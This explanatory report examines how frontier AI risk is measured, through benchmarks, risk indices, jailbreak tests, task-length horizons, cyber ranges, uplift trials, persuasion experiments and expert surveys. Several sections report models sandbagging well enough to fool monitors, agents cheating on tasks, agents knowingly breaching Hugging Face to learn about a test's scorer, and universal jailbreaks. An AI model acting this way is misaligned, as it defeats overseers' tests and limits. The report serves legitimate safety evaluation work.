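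Some tests don't need experts. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes "relative" assessments, which compare a new model with one that the developer has already tested. If the new model scores consistently lower on biology, it probably adds little biological risk. This takes little work and is often sensible, but it relies on the earlier assessment being correct.

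Every test also has a highest possible score, so scores must level off as models approach it, even if the models keep improving as fast as before. This is called saturation. On AISI's questions about troubleshooting biology experiments, experts scored 44% and the best models scored almost 90% higher, or about 83%, so the models' scores will soon have to level off. A reader who didn't know about saturation might take this as a reassuring sign that models had stopped gaining dangerous capabilities.

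### Concordia's platform

Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, combines many such tests in its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform. The platform tracks models from 15 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, in four domains: cyber offence, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. Its first report covers the third quarter of 2025.

| Domain | Test | What it measures | Result |
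|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | WMDP-Cyber | Knowledge useful for attacks | Top score rose from 68.9 to 88.0 in a year |
| Cyber | CyberSecEval2-VulnerabilityExploit | Exploiting software flaws | Top score rose from 55.4 to 91.7 |
| Cyber | CyBench | Hacking puzzles | Top score rose from 25.0 to 40.0 |
| Biology | BioLP-Bench | Troubleshooting laboratory protocols | Four models beat human experts |
| Biology | LAB-Bench-SeqQA | Understanding DNA and protein sequences | Best model 71.5, human experts 79 |
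| Biology | SciKnowEval | Refusing harmful requests | 40% of models refused more than 80% of them |
| Biology | SOSBench-Bio | Refusing harmful requests | 15% of models refused more than 80% of them |
| Chemistry | WMDP-Chem | Knowledge relevant to chemical weapons | Scores rose slightly |
| Chemistry | SOSBench-Chem | Refusing harmful requests | 30% of models refused more than 80% of them |
| Several | StrongReject | Resisting 31 methods of jailbreaking | 40% of models scored above 80 |
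| Loss of control | MASK | Honesty | Four models scored above 80, and 30% of models scored below 50 |

On SciKnowEval, 40% of models scored above 80% for refusing harmful biology requests, but only 15% did on SOSBench-Bio. A model's safety rating can therefore depend on which requests the testers chose.

The evidence for loss of control is also more indirect than the rest. Concordia treats dishonesty as an early-warning sign because a dishonest model might misrepresent its abilities or intentions. That is reasonable, but a model that lies about a fact under pressure may have no tendency to escape its developer's control.

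For each domain, the platform condenses the results into a Capability Score and a Safety Score for each model, and combines the two into a Risk Index. The index is high for a model that can do a lot of harm and has weak protections. A simple formula that behaves this way, used here as a stand-in for Concordia's own, is

Risk = Capability × (100 − Safety) / 100.

Four invented models show how it works.

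| Model | Capability | Safety | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, last year's highest risk | 50 | 60 | 20 |
| B, more capable than A | 65 | 60 | 26 |
| C, as capable as A but refuses less | 50 | 48 | 26 |
| D, very capable and well protected | 90 | 90 | 9 |

Model D is the most capable but has the lowest index. Something similar probably explains why the GPT and Claude families had consistently low indices in Concordia's first report, even though the most capable models were mostly proprietary ones like these. Reasoning models, which are trained to reason step by step, were far more capable than other models but no safer, so they made up most of the models with the worst combinations of capability and safety scores.

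### What does a 31% rise mean?

Over the year before that report, the highest Risk Index of any model so far rose by 31% in cyber offence, 38% in biology, 17% in chemistry and 50% in loss of control. These figures don't measure growth in the chance of a catastrophe, because the index doesn't include the risk model needed to turn a test score into a probability.

The figures follow the record, which can rise but never fall, so they don't describe a typical model either. A record also tends to rise when a platform tests more models. If Concordia tested 50 models one year and 50 equally risky ones the next, there would be an even chance of a new record in the second year. The model that sets the record may also have few users. The report found sharp rises in loss-of-control risk for Grok and in biological risk for Hunyuan, while risks from DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax in cyber offence, biology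 and chemistry rose early and then declined.

In the invented example, B and C each raise the record by 30%, but they need different responses. B's developer has built a stronger model and left its protections unchanged, while C's developer has weakened the protections and could restore them. A reader who sees only the index can't tell which has happened.

The percentage also depends on the scale. The top score on WMDP-Cyber rose from 68.9 to 88.0, an increase of 28%. But WMDP is a multiple-choice test with four options, so random guessing would score about 25. Measured from 25 instead of zero, the same improvement is 44%. The share of wrong answers fell by 61%. All three figures are correct, and none measures danger better than the others.

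Rankings are more reliable, because changing the scale doesn't alter the order of the models on a single test. Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest score of the frontier models on the Center's own risk index, which is consistent with Concordia's finding about the Claude family. The agreement slightly supports the ranking, but it doesn't show that either index measures real-world risk well.

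In May, Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, summarised the company's report for the first quarter of 2026 with the headline that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety on loss of control had stagnated. If so, a single average over the four domains would have hidden the stagnation, which is the more worrying result.

Version 2.0 of the platform followed on 19 July, and in August the newsletter reported that risk indices had risen "severalfold", far more than the 17% to 50% in the first report, and that multiple models had crossed a key threshold. Models improved quickly in 2026, but a new version of a platform can also bring new tests or a new way of combining them. Scoring the same old models under both versions would separate the two effects. If their indices also jumped, the change in method would explain at least part of the rise.

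### How long do safeguards hold?

A Safety Score is an average, but an attacker needs only one method that works. AISI's testers look for "universal jailbreaks", which are ways of phrasing or disguising requests that get a model to answer a wide range of harmful questions. By the time of the trends report, they had found one for every system they had tested. If an attacker has a universal jailbreak that always works, model D's safety falls from 90 to zero and its risk rises from 9 to 90.

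AISI measures how much work a jailbreak takes. It compared two systems released six months apart, both with protections against biological misuse. An expert needed 10 minutes to break the first, using a weakness that was already public. Breaking the second took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new method. This is progress, but the comparison covers only one pair of systems, in the domain that companies defend most heavily. The same model was often much easier to jailbreak for other kinds of request.

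More capable models aren't necessarily better protected. In a public competition that AISI ran with the security company Gray Swan, a model's general ability explained only about 10% of the variation in how well it resisted attack. AISI attributes the differences mostly to how much effort developers put into defence. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, are the hardest to protect because users can cheaply train away the refusals and switch off any filters. A Safety Score for the version the developer released is therefore a poor guide to how safe a malicious user's modified version would be.

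Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports the chance that a single jailbreak attempt succeeds. Attempts to get help with chemical weapons succeeded 1.4% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra, which the tracker added on 17 November 2026, and 5.7% of the time against Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon, added a day later. If attempts are independent, an attacker who keeps trying has an even chance of succeeding within about 50 attempts against the first model and 12 against the second. A developer might notice the failed attempts and close the account, so safety also depends on monitoring, which the tracker does not test.

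AISI points out that a successful jailbreak doesn't necessarily provide useful help, because the answer might be wrong or too hard for a novice to follow. The tests also concentrate on general-purpose models, and safeguards on those models don't reduce the risk from specialised biological tools, such as those that design proteins or predict how viruses mutate. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* describes an earlier assessment that rated 13 of 57 such tools "Red", meaning high concern.

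### Measuring ability by the length of a task

METR measures progress by the length of the tasks a model can complete, because scores on a fixed test eventually reach 100% but tasks can always get longer. It collects tasks, mostly in software, and measures how long each takes a skilled person. It then runs a model on all of them and fits a curve of the model's success rate against task length. Models fail more often on longer tasks, and the "50% time horizon" is the task length at which the curve predicts that the model will succeed half the time.

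The chance of success on a task that takes a person time t is roughly

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k),

where h is the time horizon and k describes how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose that h is two hours and k is 1. The model then completes 80% of half-hour tasks, 50% of two-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks. For 99% reliability, the task would have to be about a minute long. A hospital that depended on the model would care about that last figure, but a hacker who can try again after each failure might be content with the 20%.

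METR has used time horizons to argue that a model isn't yet dangerous. miclchen calls this an "inability argument" in *Best Practices for Mitigating AI Loss-of-Control Risk*. For example, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a time horizon of about 2 hours 40 minutes, which METR judged to be well below what a model would need in order to do AI research autonomously, or to copy itself and survive outside its developer's control.

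That kind of argument became harder to make within months. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a horizon of about 12 hours. For an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, METR could report only that the horizon was at least 16 hours, and in May it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. To find the task length at which a model fails half the time, METR needs to see it fail on enough tasks. If a test contained only four tasks longer than 16 hours, a model that solved one of them would appear to have a much shorter horizon than a model that solved three, and the difference could be luck. METR could write longer tasks, but it would have to pay experts to spend weeks on each one to measure how long it takes.

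AISI applies the same method to cyber tasks, using experts' estimates of how long each task would take. The length of task that models could complete half the time rose from under ten minutes in early 2023 to over an hour by mid-2025. AISI put the doubling time at roughly eight months and described that as an upper bound, so the true pace may have been faster. In May 2026, it used METR's data to calculate a doubling time of 4.2 months for the length of tasks that models complete 80% of the time. Over a year, task length grows 2.8 times if it doubles every eight months and eight times if it doubles about every four, so defences planned around the slower rate would soon be out of date.

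The estimates of task length add another source of error. If experts tend to exaggerate how long the hardest tasks would take, models will seem to have improved faster than they did.

### Attacking a simulated company

Real cyberattacks consist of many steps, and a model that can do each one separately may still fail to carry them out in sequence. AISI tests this with cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model has to break into without guidance. In the trends report, models were getting better at the easiest of the first three stages of one nine-stage range, but they rarely completed the other two.

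In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete "The Last Ones", a 32-step attack on a small and weakly defended company network. In response, AISI built harder ranges with advice from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that two OpenAI models solved the hardest of them.

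Zero Energy imitates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. Unlike AISI's earlier ranges, it has no planted route for the attacker to find. The models started on a machine with access to the network but had no passwords. To gain control of the research section, they had to recover an administrator's password hash, a scrambled form of the password. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives the typical times and costs, and Anews' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's toughest cyber test in just 5 hours* (2026) gives the number of successes.

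| Model | Successes in completed runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The models formed hypotheses about the protected services, designed experiments to test them, and built their own tools. AISI hadn't seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges. The result is more informative than a high quiz score because the models had to find a method that nobody had prepared for them.

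Twelve successes in twelve runs imply a true success rate of at least 78%, by the same reasoning as the rule of three. But that rate applies to one network, and the test made that network easier to attack than a well-run company's. AISI had disabled the models' cyber safeguards. Automated software protected individual machines, but no security staff were watching, so nobody would have noticed an intruder working for 15 hours. AISI had also turned off one group of Windows protections because it didn't work well in the simulation. A mistake in the router's settings let the models fake connections from inside the network, so they could skip breaking in through its outer machines.

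AISI calls the results of its cybersecurity test of OpenAI models "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). That is fair for what the models can do, because better tools, a larger budget or a human partner could all improve their performance. But they could succeed less often against real companies, where defenders might catch them. Peter Haigh of the NCSC similarly called the result a significant step up, but warned against taking it as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team.

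AISI spent five months on the cybersecurity test Zero Energy and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it at the first attempt, so the success rate was saturated almost immediately. Time and cost can still distinguish models, and GPT-6.2 Astra was nearly three times as fast as its predecessor. But neither shows whether the next model could successfully attack a network that people are defending. Testing that would require a new range and probably a paid security team to defend it.

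### Did the testers get the best out of the model?

A low score can mean that the model lacks an ability or that the testers failed to draw it out. Drawing out an ability is called elicitation, and much of it concerns the scaffold, the software around a model that lets it use tools and keep track of a long task. AISI spent two weeks improving the scaffold for one leading model without changing the model itself, and the model's success rate on a set of cyber tasks rose by nearly 10 percentage points. The best scaffold also reached a 25% success rate with about 13% of the computation that an unimproved one needed.

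Underestimating a model's capabilities matters most for inability arguments, in which a developer concludes that a model is safe because it failed at a dangerous task. Criminals with more patience or better tools may get the model to succeed after release. AISI acknowledges that it may be underestimating what models can do, since it often can't retrain them for a task and doesn't always build a special scaffold. Successful attempts don't have this problem, because they show that the model can do the task.

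Elicitation can distort trends too. Testers get better at it over the years, and if they put more effort into newer models, some of the apparent progress will come from the testers' work. On SWE-bench, a public test of software engineering, the best scaffolds in late 2024 raised the success rate of the best models by almost 40% compared with a basic one. Running every model with the same scaffold makes the comparison fairer, but it may understate the newest model's abilities, because that model might do better with a different scaffold.

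### Would it do so without being asked?

The risk of losing control of a model depends only partly on the model's abilities. AISI's self-replication tests cover skills that a model would need to copy itself to computers its developer doesn't control, such as passing a bank's identity checks or buying computing power. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 of these tests, and two models exceeded 60% by summer 2025. The tests are simplified, and a real escape would require a model to complete every stage in sequence. If a model had a 60% chance of passing each of four stages, and failures were independent, it would pass all four only 13% of the time. In the tests, models did well at obtaining money and computing power but worse at the later stages of copying themselves and staying in place.

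These tests do not measure whether a model would try to do these things. By the time of the trends report, AISI had not seen any model spontaneously try to replicate itself. AISI also studied sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test to hide what it can do. Models could sandbag when told to, sometimes subtly enough to fool an automated monitor. AISI then searched more than 2,700 transcripts of earlier tests for cases where a model had reasoned about underperforming without being told to, and found none.

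By the rule of three, the rate of such reasoning in those tests was probably below about 1 in 900. This bound assumes that the monitor would have recognised every case, which AISI doesn't claim. Monitors struggle to distinguish sandbagging from honest mistakes, especially on hard tasks, and a model might sandbag without writing down its reasons.

Critics of research on scheming, some of whom Shaffer Shane and colleagues cite, object that many of its tests only show how a model behaves in a contrived scenario. Researchers might tell a model to pursue a goal at all costs, then leave a file for it to find revealing that someone plans to replace it. If the model then copies itself or lies, it may be following its instructions or continuing the story the scenario sets up. The test shows that the model is capable of this behavior, but headlines present the result as evidence of a propensity. AISI's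 results illustrate the difference, since models sandbagged when asked to, but nobody detected them doing so unprompted.

Staged tests seem useful even if they show only capability. A model that can't deceive a monitor when instructed to is unlikely to manage it unprompted, so its failure is some reassurance. If a model succeeds, developers learn which defences to strengthen before one has a reason to defeat them. These results support modest claims about what a model could do, but they don't justify saying that it wants to escape.

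Evaluators can also test propensity more directly, by giving models ordinary work and no invitation to misbehave. AI45Lab, a research group in Shanghai, separates the capability for self-replication from the propensity for it in its risk framework. Gray Swan's tracker includes a benchmark of how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs. Such cheating is much less dramatic than a staged escape, but it is more relevant to everyday use. It still doesn't show that the model would do something drastic, because cutting corners on a task may have little to do with seizing power.

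The Hugging Face breach also counters part of the critique, because OpenAI's agents knowingly crossed a clear limit even though no researcher had set up a scenario that led them to do so.

Evaluation awareness weakens propensity tests and, to a lesser extent, capability tests. In a few of the transcripts that AISI searched, models noticed that they were being tested and acted differently. More realistic tests help, as does checking the model's written reasoning for signs that it has noticed, but a model could still suspect a test without saying so.

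Awareness of being tested can make models look more dangerous than they are, although the usual worry is that it makes them look safer. The agents attacked Hugging Face largely to learn about the test's scorer, and an agent doing ordinary work might not have had that motive.

### Manipulation barely appears

Concordia's four domains don't include manipulation. The frameworks of the large developers treat it tentatively. For example, one described by the Future of Life Institute (2025) has established thresholds for CBRN and cyber risks, but only an "exploratory" one for harmful manipulation. The Shanghai framework, by contrast, includes persuasion and manipulation among its seven areas of risk.

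Part of the reason is that persuasion is harder to score. A computer can check whether a model has recovered a password or cheated on a task, and an expert can say whether a protocol would work, but there is no answer key for whether an argument would change a voter's mind. Another model's rating of the argument measures only that model's assessment, not the effect on people. AISI's own figures on persuasion come from large studies in which people talked to models about politics and reported their opinions before and after.

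## Experiments with human participants

A test score measures what a model can do by itself, or with testers who know how to use it. Someone who wanted to misuse the model would have to ask it the right questions, notice when an answer was wrong, and do the physical work themselves. A model that outscores experts on a biology test may therefore be of little use to a beginner.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) measured part of this gap. Novices worked for up to 13 hours on computer-based tasks relevant to biosecurity. Access to large language models (LLMs), the kind behind chatbots, roughly quadrupled their performance on one test, and on several tests novices with access did better than experts. But the models often scored higher alone than novices did with their help, so the novices didn't get the full benefit of the models' abilities. The tasks also involved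 no laboratory work, which a biological weapon would require.

### How an uplift trial works

A beginner can attempt a task for the first time only once, with AI or without it. To compare the two, researchers can recruit many beginners and randomly choose who gets the AI. With enough people, the two groups will be about equally skilled and patient on average, so a large difference in their results probably comes from the AI.

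The group without AI can still use the internet, because an attacker without a chatbot would have search engines, textbooks and videos. If that group had no help at all, the trial would overstate the model's effect by counting information that participants could have found on Wikipedia.

Before the trial starts, the researchers choose a primary endpoint, the one outcome they will use to judge whether the AI helped. Otherwise, they could measure 20 outcomes and report only the one where the AI group happened to do better. The people who judge the results should also not know which group each result came from.

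No ethics board would let volunteers make a dangerous virus, so a biology trial needs a harmless substitute task that requires similar skills. Researchers can learn more about the real risk if the substitute closely matches the real task.

### Nine people out of 153

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest published trial of this kind in a physical laboratory. Active Site, a research organisation in Massachusetts, ran the trial between June and August 2025. The 153 participants had little or no laboratory experience, and most were undergraduates. They came to a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions and worked on five tasks without human guidance. The tasks modelled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence, but the materials were harmless and the tasks did not connect into a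 real project.

The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to the AI group and 76 to the internet group. The AI group could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' safety classifiers switched off. Everyone had received four hours of training in using such models before being assigned to a group.

The primary endpoint was completion of the three core tasks. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) succeeded, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). One more success in the AI group would have made the rates nearly equal.

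The AI group did better at some of the individual tasks. In the task of keeping cells alive, 53 of its 77 members succeeded, compared with 42 of 76 in the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. The difference was significant when Hong and colleagues counted only people who had attended nearly every session, but dropping the others partly undoes the randomisation, since AI might affect who gives up. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. That is decent evidence that the models helped people get further, even though few finished.

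### Where the figure of 1.4 comes from

Because there were so few completions, the researchers also fitted a statistical model that combined the results of all five tasks. They chose the model after seeing the data, which makes it weaker evidence than the primary endpoint. They estimated that AI would multiply the success rate on a "typical" task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. The range includes a lower success rate, no effect, and more than a doubling.

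For the three core tasks together, the estimate was 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35), not 1.42. Fewer people in the AI group completed these tasks, but the estimate is still above 1 because the model also uses results from the tasks where AI seemed to help. That is reasonable if AI helps with all of the tasks to a similar degree, but if it helps with some and misleads people on others, the combined figure hides the difference.

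A modest uplift on each task could also compound over a long project. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a project has ten steps, and that a novice has a 50% chance of passing each one with the internet and 70% with AI, which is an uplift of 1.4. If the steps are independent, the chance of finishing rises from about 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 35. Real steps aren't independent, because people who pass the early ones tend to be more skilled, and people can usually try again after a failure. The estimate for the three core tasks shows no sign of compounding, but its range is too wide to rule it out.

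### What the trial could have missed

A trial's power is the chance that it will detect an effect of a given size. Hong and colleagues planned for 90% power on the assumption that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. For success rates p₁ and p₂, the number of people needed in each group is roughly

n ≈ 8.6 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)².

The 8.6 comes from the 90% power and a 5% chance of a false alarm. The planned rates give about 72 people per group, close to the 75 the researchers chose.

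The tasks turned out to be much harder than the researchers expected. If 6.6% of people succeed with the internet and AI doubles that to 13.2%, the formula gives a required sample size of about 350 people in each group, or 700 in total, but the trial had 153.

The counts show the same problem. Given five successes in the internet group, the AI group would have needed at least 13 for the difference to be significant. If AI had truly doubled the success rate, the researchers should have expected about ten. Hong and colleagues calculate that they had only a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success, and a 73% chance if it tripled them.

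The trial therefore gives good evidence against a very large effect, such as AI letting most novices finish. It can't distinguish a useless model from one that doubles the number of people who succeed, and a doubling would matter a great deal when estimating the risk of a pandemic.

The result was still informative because many people had expected more. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would finish. One of the trial's senior authors, writing for METR, reports that several people lowered their estimates of the current risk after seeing the result. However, Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* notes that how much such results matter for biosecurity depends on factors outside the trial.

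### Poor advice or clumsy hands?

The success rate may have been low because laboratory work takes practice, in which case better chatbots may not help novices much. But if novices failed because the models gave them bad advice, the next generation of models could raise the success rate.

Some of the participants' reports support the first explanation. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, perhaps because watching someone do a procedure teaches more than reading about it. Between the second and eighth weeks, people in the AI group became less confident that the models were helping, while people in the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped them.

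*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) presented evidence for the second explanation. Researchers from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and RAND re-examined the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models. They focused on one core task that began with choosing the right materials and method, a step that requires only a computer. By the original count, 56 people in the AI group had requested the right materials but only 12 completed the task, which made the laboratory work look like the main obstacle.

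Many of the 56 had requested wrong materials along with the right ones, and then used the wrong ones. By the new count, only 29 people had used a combination that could have worked. Twelve of them succeeded, which is 41%, about twice the rate implied by the original count. That could be too high, because the people who chose wrongly might have failed in the laboratory anyway, but poor laboratory skills clearly weren't the only problem.

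Rodriguez and colleagues also found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions better. This is a good reason to expect more uplift from a new trial, but it doesn't show how much more. Even with better advice, novices would still have to do the laboratory work, where more than half of the 29 failed.

### Testing plans instead of actions

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a later experiment that took a different approach to the ethical problem. Researchers from Amazon and outside specialists tested an unnamed model before its release. They asked 527 non-experts to write plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, and experts graded the plans without knowing who had used AI. In the biological, chemical and radiological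 scenarios, the goal was to cause 100 or more casualties, which is above California's threshold for a catastrophe but far below the other thresholds.

Some participants wrote a plan with the model from the start. Others wrote one using the internet and then improved it with the model, and a control group used only the internet. For both new and improved plans, the researchers counted uplift as "material" only if the model raised the grade by at least a tenth of the scale. They found material uplift for radiological plans but not for biological ones. After they added safeguards, the model no longer exceeded their limits.

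Because the definition is strict, "no material uplift" could still mean a smaller benefit, or one that appeared only for new plans or only for improved ones. The experts also had to guess whether a plan would work, since nobody could try it. The Active Site trial had the opposite weakness, because the volunteers did the work themselves but the task was harmless. Gupta and colleagues accept that no study of this subject can avoid the problem, because researchers must not let anyone carry out the plans.

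### AI against debaters and canvassers

Persuasion is much easier to study because a conversation takes minutes instead of weeks, and researchers can ask people what they think before and after it. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) report four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. They first published the results in June 2026 and have since revised them.

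In three of the experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. They then exchanged text messages with either an AI or a human persuader, typically for 14 minutes, and rated the proposal again. Nobody told them which kind of partner they had. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. The persuasive effect is the shift in opinion compared with that group.

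The human persuaders had a financial incentive to try hard, since the best debaters, canvassers and tournament winners could each win up to £1,000. The debaters, who included four world champions, also chose the topics and were paid to prepare for about eight hours.

| Human persuaders | Number | Their effect, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
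| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

Each of these leads has a 95% range of about 1.5 points either way, so they are very unlikely to be due to luck. These experiments had roughly 1,000 conversations for each human group, which gave them the statistical power that the biology trial lacked.

Hackenburg and colleagues then tried to close the gap by letting 43 of the debaters practise against the AI, study their earlier conversations and see what the AI would have written in their place. The debaters improved by about one point, which could have been chance. The AI normally wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words in a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters.

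The AI's advantage therefore seems to come from the amount of information it can supply. It normally made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and about 12 when slowed down. Across the groups of persuaders, the total number of claims predicted the persuasive effect very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. People's sense that a partner had lied was almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were inaccurate.

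The fourth experiment measured behaviour. After a conversation with an AI or a professional canvasser, people could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers raised it by 7 pence. The paper describes the AI as more than three times as effective, but the canvassers' true effect could plausibly be from 1.5 to 11.6 pence, so the ratio is much less certain than the finding that the AI raised donations by more than the canvassers did.

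Most of the effect on opinions faded. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, 2,782 people from the first three experiments rated the same proposals, most of them about ten months after taking part. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months after the fourth experiment.

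### From a conversation to a catastrophe

An AI that uses facts and arguments to change someone's mind about a policy is doing what campaigners ordinarily do, which is very different from manipulation that sets off mass violence. The experiments are still relevant because inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, so a dishonest campaign would probably be almost as persuasive as an honest one. But nobody tested threats, blackmail, false identities or months of feigned friendship, and an ethics board would be unlikely to approve such a test.

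The experiments differ most from a real campaign in reach. The participants were paid to hold a conversation, while a real campaign has to find people who will talk to it. The covert operations that OpenAI exposed in 2024 struggled to find an audience. If a campaign got 1% of a country's 50 million voters into conversations as effective as those in the experiments, the average voter's opinion would move by 0.13 points at first and by 0.02 points ten months later. This could matter in a very close vote held the next day, but it would hardly transform a society.

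A company that runs a popular chatbot does not have this difficulty, since hundreds of millions of people already talk to these systems every week. If the company, or someone who had gained control of its model, wanted to push one view, repeated conversations might keep the effect from fading. Hackenburg and colleagues list the effect of repetition as an open question. Rival campaigns that also used AI could partly cancel each other out, but not if one company decided which side its model would argue for.

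Cost may matter more than how AI compares with world champions. The canvassers earned £140 an hour and could hold one conversation at a time. An AI only as persuasive as an average canvasser would let a small group run a campaign that once needed thousands of workers.

The experiments also report averages, but a catastrophe might depend on unusual people. A model that drove a few people to violence and left nearly everyone else unmoved would look harmless. About 1,500 people talked to the AI in the donation experiment. By the rule of three, a reaction that affected 1 person in 500 could have been absent from that group. At that rate, it would affect 1.4 million of 700 million weekly users.

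### Volunteers, attackers and old models

New models come out faster than researchers can run trials. According to the post for METR, four new frontier models appeared while the biology trial was running. The results came out in February 2026, six months after the trial ended. The trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, whereas companies typically have days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. The post proposes running trials about twice a year to check whether the cheaper tests of models can be trusted. It acknowledges that this works only if developers can strengthen a model's safeguards after release, so it would not work for models that anyone can download.

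Volunteers also differ from attackers, who might work for years, recruit a trained biologist or learn to use the models properly. In the biology trial, participants could not study outside the sessions, and 40% of the AI group never showed a model a photograph of their work. But participants also had advantages that an attacker would lack: a working laboratory, a supply of materials, models without safety classifiers, and no need to hide from the police. According to the post for METR, it is not yet known whether such trials overestimate or underestimate the real effect. The post calls for trials with experts, who are harder to recruit and whose success is harder to define.

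Uplift trials also can't measure whether AI changes the number of people who attempt an attack, because every participant is assigned to try. Outside a trial, someone who would have given up might keep going because AI convinced them the project was possible. If AI doubled the number of attempts and left the success rate unchanged, the expected number of successful attacks would double, but a perfectly run uplift trial would find no effect.

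## Expert estimates and quantitative risk models

Several factors in the risk of catastrophe, including the number of attempted attacks, have not been measured, so any estimate of the overall risk has to rely on judgement. Some researchers ask experts directly how likely a catastrophe is. Others break the path to catastrophe into steps, ask experts about each one, and calculate the overall risk from the answers.

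### How 272 experts reached their figures

Saeri and colleagues ran the MIT expert study in three rounds, in September, October and November 2025. For the period to 2030, they asked each expert to spread 100 percentage points over five levels of severity for each risk. An expert who was fairly relaxed about a risk might put 40 points on "minor", 35 on "substantial", 20 on "severe" and 5 on "catastrophic". The points on the top level are that expert's probability of catastrophe.

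Before revising their answers in the second and third rounds, the experts saw charts of everyone's ratings and the written reasons. The survey form contained each expert's earlier answers, which saved time but also made it easy to leave an answer unchanged. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds.

The experts rated each risk under two scenarios. In "business as usual", companies and governments add no new measures against AI risks. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks. The published probabilities are averages of the experts' estimates. The table shows five of the 24 risks. For misalignment, the paper gives only the "pragmatic mitigations" figure and the 8-point fall from "business as usual", so the "business as usual" figure in the table is approximate.

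| Risk | Catastrophe by 2030, business as usual | With pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% |
| AI misalignment | About 17% | 9% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% |

These categories don't match the four catastrophic risks well. "Weapons and cyberattacks" groups biological weapons with other weapons and cyberattacks, so the study has no separate figure for an AI-enabled pandemic. "Dangerous capabilities" overlaps with all four risks because it covers models that can deceive, persuade, hack, help design weapons or spread copies of themselves, whether or not a person is misusing them.

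The averages also hide a lot of disagreement. Most experts expected roughly "substantial" harm from a typical risk, but they differed sharply over how many points to put on "catastrophic". Suppose, for example, that 80 out of 100 experts say 2% and the other 20 say 60%. The average is 13.6%, which none of them said, while the median is 2%.

For dangerous capabilities, the study gives a 95% range of 16.9% to 26.4%. This range indicates how much the average might have changed with a different set of similar experts. It doesn't measure how much the experts disagreed or how wrong they might all be.

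The choice of experts also matters. Each person rated only the risks they claimed to know about, so the number of raters per risk ranged from 34 to 163. People often study a danger because it worries them. About one in five of the experts invited by email or through colleagues completed the survey, and the most concerned may have been the most willing to take part. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge both problems. They also asked everyone to pick their three greatest concerns from the full list. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth on that question but 20th for severity, which suggests that the ranking depends on who answers and how the question is asked.

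### Can 18 risks each have a 10% chance?

The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe under business as usual. If these 18 risks were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance, the probability of at least one AI catastrophe by 2030 would be 1 − 0.9^18, or about 85%.

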